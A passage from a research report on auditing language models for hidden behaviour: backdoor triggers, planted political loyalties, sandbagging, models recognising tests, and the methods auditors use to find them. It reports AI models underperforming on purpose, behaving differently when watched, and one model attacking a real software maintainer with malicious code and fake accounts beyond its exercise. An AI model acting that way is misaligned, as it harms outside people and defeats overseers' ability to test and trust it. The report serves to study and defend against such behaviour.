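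The formula holds only if the grader recognises every bad answer. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. A grader may catch far fewer when the misbehaviour is subtle, such as slightly slanted advice. The prompts also have to be independent, so running 100 prompts 100 times each does not count as 10,000 independent tests.

For a backdoor, the main problem is that the limit applies only to prompts drawn the way the auditor drew them. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of five tokens (the word pieces a model reads) from a vocabulary of 100,000. Five random tokens have a 1 in 100,000⁵, or 1 in 10²⁵, chance of matching it. Longer prompts help a little, since a prompt of 1,000 random tokens has 996 places where the trigger could begin. But an auditor who tested a billion of these prompts every second would still wait about 300,000 years, on average, for the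 first match.

A trigger made of common words would turn up sooner in real prompts than in random tokens. But whoever planted the trigger can type it in and get the bad behaviour every time. The 0.03% limit would give no protection against someone who chooses the prompt, even though it would still be correct for prompts like the auditor's.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

An auditor can learn more from each prompt by measuring the probability that it gets a bad answer. A model's answers vary from run to run, so this probability may be above zero even for a prompt that the model nearly always refuses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the prompt's *elicitation probability* and use the highest values in a small test to predict the highest values among many more prompts.

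Let p now be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−log p ≈ C·n^(−k)

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test. Here is a simplified example. In a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and the worst prompt reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third while n grew tenfold. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts should reach about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test in which every answer looked fine would then have predicted trouble after release.

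Jones and colleagues tried this on four versions of Claude, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the result for the worst prompt in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time.

The forecast assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the highest probabilities keep rising along the same curve. A backdoor with an exact trigger breaks the second assumption, because its elicitation probability can jump from almost zero to almost one. The ten worst ordinary prompts would then contain no information about the trigger. The method is better suited to behaviour whose probability changes gradually from prompt to prompt, such as when a model usually refuses a request but sometimes complies.

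### Getting a model to reveal itself

An auditor can try to make the model reveal its hidden behaviour instead of relying on chance to find the trigger. The simplest way is to ask the model whom it is loyal to and when. A model trained to conceal a loyalty may deny it, so auditors have developed methods for eliciting the information despite the denial.

One technique is *prefilling*. A language model works by continuing a text, so the auditor can write the beginning of the model's answer, such as half a sentence admitting to a loyalty, and let the model finish it. The auditor hopes that the model has learned to start with a denial and will say something different when its answer starts another way. In a variant, the auditor puts the opening inside what looks like a private scratchpad.

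The auditor can also remove the formatting that marks a text as a chat and give the model a plain sentence to complete. This may get around habits that the model learned only for its role as an assistant. The auditor can also have the model write the user's messages as well as its own. If training has taught the model what kind of user it should help, the users it invents may reflect some of that. Several of these methods need a service that lets the customer write part of the answer or bypass the chat format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

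An automated auditor can build up a situation over a long conversation, which fixed prompts cannot do. Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, uses one language model to test another. A person writes an instruction about what to look for. The auditing model then plays the user over many turns and can invent the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A language model acting as judge then scores the transcript. A person can run hundreds of these conversations without writing any of them.

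Another black-box method uses a model's explanations. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied models that sort texts into categories, such as toxic or harmless. They asked each model for a category and a short reason, then measured how much of the reason's wording came from the text. A trigger often changed the category without producing a reason that fitted the text. The method flagged at most 3.7% of clean texts. In 39 of 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack, it missed no more than 10% of the triggered texts.

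The check did much worse when the attacker also trained the model to give plausible reasons. In that test, on news articles, it missed between 69% and 92% of texts containing the trigger, even with a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean texts. A more elaborate check missed between 46% and 63%. Both checks work only when someone submits a text containing the trigger, so they can help an operator screen inputs to a model in use, but they do little for an auditor who has to judge the model before release without knowing the trigger.

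### The narrow secret loyalty study

Lamerton and Roger tested several of these methods on the models they had trained to favour one politician. These were versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The training set had 60,237 invented conversations. In some, a user with extreme views wanted to help the politician, and the model encouraged drastic action. In others, the user was not extreme or supported a different politician, and the model refused.

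Training on the refusals made the loyalty narrow. In new conversations written by a different language model, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time when it was supposed to, but in at most 1 of 100 conversations about other politicians. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the refusals showed it in 19 of 100 such conversations, though some of those may be grading errors. An auditor therefore has more chances to detect the loyalty if the attacker leaves out the refusals.

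At each of the auditors' five levels of knowledge, Lamerton and Roger tried five methods: direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, plain-text completion, and letting the model write the user's messages. Each method had ten prompts, and the model answered each prompt three times, which makes 150 answers per model at each level. The table gives the share of answers that revealed the loyalty.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
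|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The activating condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

An auditor who starts with no suspicion is at level 1 or 2, where the methods found nothing. None of them showed any sign of working until the auditor knew who benefited. But the samples are small. Thirty clean answers from one method rule out only a success rate above about 10%, and the evidence is weaker still because each prompt was repeated three times.

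The level 4 percentages are shares of answers, not of models, so even a low percentage can give an auditor who asks repeatedly a good chance of getting a true admission. The 7-billion-parameter model revealed its loyalty in 5 of 30 answers to direct questions. At that rate, an auditor who asked 20 times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one true admission, but recognising it would be difficult. Lamerton and Roger used a language model to pick out answers that seemed to reveal the loyalty, then checked each by hand. Only 71 of the 106 it picked were correct, although the researchers had described the loyalty to it and warned it that models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden objectives.

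The hand check counted a confession only if it had the right politician, condition and behaviour. By this standard, the original Qwen models, which had no planted loyalty, gave no false alarms at any level. This is encouraging for level 5, where the prompts named both the politician and the condition. It is less informative at the lower levels, because a false confession about somebody else would not have counted. A real auditor would not know the right answer and would have to investigate that confession.

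Petri did no better at the first three levels. Its scores for the trained models were close to those for the untrained ones, and a manual check found that the loyalty appeared in none of the conversations. At level 5, the loyalty appeared in 8, 10 and 8 of 20 conversations with the small, medium and large models. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20. Under enough pressure from an extreme user, a weak model may encourage almost anything, so the behaviour alone does not show that anyone planted it.

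One way to deal with this is to repeat the tests with other names. Lamerton and Roger did this with four other politicians in the level-5 tests on the 7-billion-parameter model. The fixed prompts produced apparent evidence of loyalty in 18% of answers for the real beneficiary and in 4% to 8% for the others. Three of Petri's four scores also separated the real beneficiary from the rest. An auditor with a list of suspects could use this comparison, but would also have to guess the condition. With 1,000 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the search would take two million conversations.

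Inspecting the training data worked better, even without any information about the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones so that 12.5%, 6.25% or about 3.1% of the data was poisoned. With all three mixes, the loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the conversations meant to activate it. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 100 random conversations from each mix and asked it to rate how concerning each one was as training data. Of the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 were poisoned. Anyone who read the flagged conversations would have seen explicit encouragement of political violence.

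These counts are tiny, but they suggest how the method would perform if poisoned data were rarer. In each sample, Haiku wrongly gave the top rating to two clean conversations, or about 2%. In the first sample, it found 5 of the roughly 12 poisoned conversations expected. If the same rates applied to the gibberish experiment, where 0.00016% of the training text was poisoned, Haiku would raise about 30,000 false alarms for every poisoned document it found. Data that taught a model to recommend one company's products slightly too often would also look much less alarming than data about political violence. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker could write training data to evade this kind of check.

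The study's auditors had ten prompts per method and 20 Petri conversations per level, and a well-funded audit could try far more. But the attackers also had few resources. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, and Lamerton and Roger expect that better training data would close that gap.

### Models that recognise a test

The statistical limit assumes that the model treats a test like ordinary use. A model that can tell them apart may behave well whenever an auditor is present, and someone could plant this behaviour. Lamerton and Roger gave their level-3 auditor the activating conditions, which included signs that the scenario was real and not a researcher's probe. A model that recognises a test may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform.

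Recent models often consider whether they are being tested, even though no one deliberately trained them to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests. This happened more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with little supervision, where an auditor would most want to see how the model naturally reacts.

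In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, on a simulated network with a live internet connection. The model attacked a real software project outside the exercise by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The incident led to a closer study, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

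Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). They replayed the task in a simulation, starting from the model's summary of its earlier work, and added facts to the summary showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four facts added, the model usually answered correctly, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With 16, it still attacked in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

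Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This is a serious problem for direct questioning, because a model can give the right answer about a situation in an interview and then act against that answer in the middle of a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues then used Petri to run eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each with a clear rule about which targets were allowed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore cannot say how much of the drop in attempts comes from better behaviour and how much from better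 recognition of tests.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, and in 89% its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might act differently if it took the targets to be real. An auditor should still not dismiss such behaviour, because Mythos 5 attacked real people while describing them as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has stated that nothing is real.

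Models that never attack in a test can hold back for different reasons. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the obstacles were smaller. AISI could see this difference because it had the models' full written reasoning, and the final actions alone would not have shown it.

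One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. But other AISI tests, which found no spontaneous sabotage by Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7, carried a warning that the models might have behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. Tests also have to become more realistic as models get better at recognising them. By October, Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often.

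### The case for black-box testing, and the case against relying on it

Black-box testing is cheap, and it works on closed models, which outsiders may be able to use only through an API. It doesn't require the developer's cooperation, which matters if the developer is suspected of hiding the behaviour. Other people can also repeat it. For example, anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and run a test like CrowdStrike's.

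Tests are harder to repeat reliably through an API, because the vendor can change the model behind it. An auditor also has to trust that customers get the same model that the auditor tested.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 conference paper that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. The secret loyalty study supports this for clean results. At the first three levels of knowledge, the auditor could not distinguish the trained models from the untrained ones, so a clean result did not show which kind had been audited. More prompts of the same kind might not have helped, and an auditor without the weights would have had few other options. Lamerton and Roger suggest that white-box tools might do better, since linear probes have detected simpler backdoors, but they did not test any on their own models.

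An output test that finds undisclosed behaviour refutes the claim that there is none. A clean result supports only a claim about the particular behaviours and kinds of input tested. For example, if the grader is good and the model did not recognise the test, a clean result can support the claim "We ran 10,000 ordinary customer requests and found no insecure code", but not the much broader claim that the model has no backdoor.

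## Fine-tuning a model to reveal a concealed capability

A model that does badly on a test of hacking skills may be unable to hack, or it may be sandbagging. Its answers can look the same in both cases. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can check for sandbagging by training a copy on a few correct solutions and repeating the test. A few solutions are far too little to teach hacking to a model that knows nothing about it, so if the score jumps, the model probably had most of the ability already.

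If the training runs on the vendor's machines, the auditor has to trust the vendor to train the right model in the way the auditor asked.

### Possessing a capability and exhibiting it

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish two meanings of "the model can do this". A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality answers to a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. If a model possesses a capability but the auditor doesn't know a reasonable prompt that elicits it, the capability is hidden from the auditor.

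One good prompt can show that a model has a capability, but an auditor would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to show that the model lacks it, which is as hopeless as trying every possible trigger. Fine-tuning avoids this search by changing the model so that ordinary prompts reveal the capability.

The definition excludes abilities that no prompt brings out but a little training would add. These abilities also matter for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can do the training.

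### Password-locked models

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could reveal abilities they had deliberately hidden in models. They trained a capable model to perform at its full ability when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because they knew the password, they could measure the hidden ability and how much of it fine-tuning recovered without the password.

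The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining the mistake in faulty code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. A fifth task, applying a chain of simple invented functions to four digits, used tiny models trained from scratch.

On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, where each answer is one of four letters and so carries at most two bits of information, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer teaches the model more than a single letter does and is harder to memorise.

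Training on one kind of problem usually unlocked other kinds as well, both across areas of mathematics and between mathematics and coding. This often happened even when each area had its own password.

Poor demonstrations worked less well, however many there were. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what they could do with the password.

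Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model attempts many problems, a grader marks the attempts, and training reinforces the good ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes, but it did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one. Training can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. One of their methods used 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 attempts. A model that gave a correct answer only once in a million attempts would have about a 3% chance of producing even one in that many.

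The lock in these experiments may have been shallow because the researchers added it at the end of training. In the toy task, models that had the lock from the start could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues did not study models deliberately made to resist fine-tuning, which a dishonest developer might try to build.

### Harder locks

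*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, added a harder kind of lock called circuit-breaking, which trains a model in a way that disrupts its activations whenever it would use the hidden ability. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), Hofstätter's team found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but that only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Le and colleagues made eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuning worked on all of them.

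Fine-tuning did not always work as well on the benchmark's own models. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested two password-locked and two circuit-broken versions of Mistral, an open model, in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and those for fine-tuning are averages over five attempts.

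| Method | Locked, first model | Locked, second model | Circuit-broken, first model | Circuit-broken, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |

An auditor who used only one of these methods would have badly underestimated at least one model. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between attempts, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points on the first locked model. Training only selected *attention heads* (the components that carry information between positions in a text) averaged 52% on both locked models. It seems sensible to try several methods and believe the highest score, since a low score may only mean that the method failed.

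Le and colleagues recovered hidden abilities without any training by editing activations as the model ran. They compared a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged, found the direction in which they differed, and set the model's position along that direction to its honest value. This closed 94% to 101% of the gap between hidden and visible performance on the eleven locked models, but the method failed on circuit-broken models. The researchers found the honest value by running each locked model with its password. A real auditor wouldn't have the password and would need another way to get honest answers for comparison.

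### Adding random noise

Another technique is to add random noise to the model's weights. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) report that this can considerably improve a sandbagging model's performance. The noise may disrupt whatever makes the model underperform before it destroys the ability itself. A model that isn't sandbagging should mostly get worse. The auditor needs the weights and a test to run at different noise levels, but no demonstrations.

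Later results suggest that noise works mainly on models that sandbag because their prompt tells them to. Niyigaba and colleagues found that it raised the MMLU score of one such model, Qwen3-32B, from 27% to 56%, though another model's score fell slightly. It failed on all eleven password-locked models that Le and colleagues made. An auditor who has the weights also controls the prompt and can delete an instruction to sandbag. The experiments on prompted models are still relevant if those models resemble one that decides for itself to underperform, but nobody has shown that they do.

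### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a more realistic test that AISI ran with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. A red team of three or four people chose the tests and prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging and three of which were benign. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests on which they sandbagged.

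The sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar sandbagged on most tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises in which it could use software tools. Both stopped sandbagging when given a password, which let the red team prove that they still had the ability.

The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits. Baobab, a benign model, used too many double negatives, as did Oak. Maple, also benign, sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look larger. For comparison, the blue team had an unaltered copy of the small Llama model, which it knew was benign.

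The blue team had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could not train the models, and another 80 in the second, when it could train them. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
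| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have averaged two and a half. The team's probabilities are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the team could win only by assigning every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%.

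In the first phase, the team mostly read transcripts and tried different prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked like a weaker model's honest mistakes, and the team concluded in its report that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The benign models, meanwhile, looked suspicious. An AI agent helping to read the transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test, because a score so close to half might be deliberate. The team suspected Yew, even though it behaved like the reference model, because they expected a model of its apparent size to perform better.

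Prompting misled the team too. They tried worked examples and sixteen other instructions, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Some benign models improved more than Cedar did. The team correctly suspected Oak on the hacking exercises after an 8-point rise, but prompting also raised many false alarms.

The blue team had done better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three benign models. One of the sandbagging models, trained on examples written by a model told to underperform, sometimes made obviously deliberate errors.

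### What the linear probes found

The blue team also trained linear probes to recognise deception. To get training examples, they told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, added a true or false statement, and recorded the model's activations. They then ran the probes on the models' test answers.

The probes gave consistently high deception scores for Cedar, and for no other model, on many tests. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that Cedar's scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. The blue team's first-phase answers would have been somewhat better if it had relied on the probes, but it did not trust them enough.

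The team using the probes had reason to be cautious. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had intended. The probing team could see this happening but had no good way to correct for it. Maple's scores also looked high, but only because the probing team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. With a larger and more varied set, the difference disappeared.

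The probes failed on Oak, scoring it no higher when it sandbagged than when it had the password. The blue team avoided being misled by first testing each probe, telling the model to sandbag and checking whether the deception score rose. Oak's score did not rise, so the team ignored that probe. An auditor can run this test without knowing whether the model is hiding anything, but a probe that passes may still miss sandbagging that nobody asked for.

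The red team was not allowed to train its models specifically to fool probes. A dishonest developer would have no such restriction.

### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model, Claude, solving a problem from the test. They trained the suspect model on it repeatedly and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's scores rose sharply on multiple tests and exceeded its scores with the password. The team became confident that Cedar was sandbagging.

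The team ran out of time to try fine-tuning on the hacking exercises, so it missed Oak. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points. They think this would have convinced the team.

The team had tried to compensate by training Oak on other tasks, but this made matters worse. Oak's performance on the hacking exercises did not change, so the team lowered its suspicion of Oak from 93% to 49%. By contrast, one demonstration from a science test had raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points.

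The likely reason is that Cedar sandbagged on the science test too, so training it to answer properly there weakened a habit that also affected its hacking. Oak was not sandbagging on the tasks it was trained on, so training it on good answers to them was unlikely to change what it did on the hacking exercises. This also helps explain why training transferred so well in the 2024 experiments, where the researchers had locked all the tasks. An auditor who tests for a dangerous ability by training the model on a harmless one could therefore miss a model that sandbags selectively.

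Training models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests got worse. Cedar and Oak had been giving weak answers without refusing, so there was no refusal to remove.

### Why removal is easier than detection

Training on one demonstration removed the sandbagging from every sandbagging model, on each task where the model had sandbagged. It worked less well for detecting sandbagging, because benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on the science test. The small Llama reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems, and it gained the same amount on those problems after training on a coding example. Improvement across tasks was therefore not a reliable sign of sandbagging either.

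A benign model can also perform below its ability. For example, it may give the right answer in the wrong format or stop too soon on a long problem. Fine-tuning improves performance in these cases too, so a higher score does not show why the model had underperformed.

Sometimes the demonstration also gives away the answer. In one test, models played noughts and crosses against a program that always made the same replies, so after seeing one good game, most could repeat its moves and score nearly 100%.

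Flagging only large improvements may not reliably separate the two groups. If the auditor left out noughts and crosses, a 20-point threshold would flag Oak's 35-point gain but not the 10-point gains of Baobab and the reference model. However, this threshold is easy to choose only because we already know which models were sandbagging. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain did not come from undoing sandbagging, and a benign model could have room for a similar gain. Keeping the best of several trained versions can also inflate the result, because some will score well by luck.

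For some purposes, it is enough to remove sandbagging through training. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use its score after training without knowing why the original score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training for now. But a higher score after training does not disprove a developer's claim that its model does not sandbag.

The game was also too small to estimate how often either approach would work. Taylor and colleagues had ten models in total, including those from the trial game, and one blue team. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model pursuing its own goal might be harder to train out of sandbagging than a password-locked one, because it could perform well on tasks that looked like training and continue to underperform elsewhere.

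After the game, they also tried adding noise. The best noise level raised a model's score by an average of 9% on tasks where it was sandbagging and 4% on tasks where it was performing well. A model that started at 50% would rise to about 54.5% in the first case and 52% in the second. That difference is too small to show reliably whether a single model is sandbagging.

### Behaviour that the auditor cannot demonstrate

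To use fine-tuning this way, the auditor must be able to name the missing ability and show the model what a good answer looks like. This is possible with a password-locked model, which underperforms until someone supplies the password, because the auditor can see the poor answers and train against them. Most backdoored models behave well until someone supplies the trigger, so the auditor has no bad answers to correct. For example, if a model writes secure code on every prompt the auditor tries, training it on more secure code only teaches it to do what it already does.

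Such training may still weaken a backdoor by accident, but it did so unreliably in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments and their follow-up. It can also make one stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour in two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, that sent users' requests to a server controlled by the attacker. At first, the behaviour appeared in at most 0.2% of cases. The researchers then gave the models ordinary reinforcement learning, with clean data and an unaltered reward. By the end, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 98% of cases on the training prompts and in 13% to 30% on new ones.

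Training reinforced use of the backdoor, although nobody had designed the reward to encourage it, because the server returned good answers that raised the models' scores. In the Qwen model, the behaviour did not appear in the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it occurred almost every time. An auditor who examined the model early in training could have found no backdoor and wrongly concluded that the finished model had none.

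In another experiment, the behaviour depended on a trigger. Before reinforcement learning, even the correct trigger rarely produced it. Afterwards, the trigger produced it on about 30% of new prompts for Qwen and 73% for Claude. Without the trigger, Claude showed the behaviour about 7% of the time and Qwen never did, so an auditor testing the trained Qwen model without the trigger would still have found nothing.

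Reading the training transcripts did not reliably reveal the problem either. Lai and colleagues asked a language model to look for suspicious conduct in a small sample of them, and only one of its 22 alarms was correct. They think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably catch the problem.

Reinforcement learning strengthened the backdoor only when the attacker's server was reachable during training and the behaviour earned a reward. The same training failed to strengthen the backdoor when the researchers planted it more weakly. The experiment therefore does not show that further training generally makes backdoors worse, but it does show that an audit of one version of a model cannot be relied on for the next, even if everything added in between is clean. The same problem could arise when a customer downloads an audited model and trains it further.

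### When the model is better than its demonstrators

Good enough demonstrations become harder to find as models improve. In the 2024 experiments, a locked model trained on a weaker model's answers often still performed well below its hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's early tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which used demonstrations from an older Claude. If the best human experts are also weaker than the model, training it on their solutions could fall short in the same way.

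One remedy is to train only on the weaker model's good answers. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning can fail to recover a withheld ability that training on demonstrations restores quickly, even when the demonstrations are good answers selected from a smaller model's output. But someone has to recognise which answers are good, and the smaller model may not produce any on problems far beyond its ability.

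Reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge answers, which can be much easier than producing them. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests even if no available expert could have written the program. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training first on mediocre demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning often reached high performance faster than reinforcement learning alone. The demonstrations can fall short of the model's hidden ability if they help the model produce a few answers worth reinforcing.

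For open-ended work, such as choosing a promising research direction, there may be no expert who can demonstrate the best answer and no test that can identify it. Taylor and colleagues suggest that auditors may have to train the model on tasks they can check and hope that the improvement carries over, which it did not with Oak. If the score stayed low after such training, the auditor would still not know whether the model lacked the ability or was withholding it.

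## Searching a model's weights and activations for a trigger

An auditor who has a model's weights can search for an input that makes the model behave abnormally, a method called *trigger inversion*. It has worked well on image classifiers, but language models have far too many possible inputs and answers for the same kind of search. Microsoft's scanner avoids much of the search by getting the model to repeat its training data.

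### From image classifiers to language models

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for a backdoor by comparing how small a patch can make a network assign images to each class. Suppose a network sorts photographs of road signs into ten types, and someone has trained it to classify any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. The auditor, who doesn't know about the sticker, has a computer start with a random patch for each type. The computer adjusts the patch's pixels until the network classifies almost any sign with that patch as that type, while keeping the patch as small as possible. A large enough patch will change any network's classification. But if nine of the types need a patch that covers a quarter of the picture and "speed limit" needs only a few pixels, the network probably has a backdoor.

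This works because there are only ten answers to try and because pixels can change gradually. The computer can calculate whether making a pixel slightly brighter would help, then adjust the pixels in many small steps. Neither condition holds for a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible answers of ten tokens, and the auditor doesn't know which one the trigger produces. Tokens can't change gradually either, because there are no intermediate tokens between "cat" and "tax".

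IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI in which research teams competed to build detectors that could tell backdoored models from clean ones. The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and reached large language models in 2024. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, though it needs a lot of computing power. The other main approach, looking for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, was quick and did best on small models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

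Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models. Reese and colleagues call large language models an "unsolved security challenge" and believe traditional detection methods require too much computation to be practical for them.

The programme also found "natural trojans", which nobody had planted. For example, if most of the cows in a network's training images are on grass, the network may learn to rely on the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger.

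### When the auditor knows what the backdoor does

In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues made the search easier by assuming the auditor knows the attacker's aim. They trained a few hundred backdoored models. In some, a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

One standard search tool decides which token to swap next using the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the output. It found strings that made the models comply, but these were generic jailbreaks, never the planted trigger. A second tool measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusals, on the theory that a planted trigger would disturb them more than a jailbreak would. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

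The researchers also tested 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, one at a time. The planted trigger worked well in most models, but so did many other tokens. In one model, Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle. Clean models have jailbreaks too, so an auditor who finds a string that gets past the model's refusals still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor has no chance of finding a backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. The mechanism resembles a backdoor, so a search for any unusual behaviour would turn up many harmless examples. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to be the formal paper on their benchmark, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the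 backdoor.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft designed to work without knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

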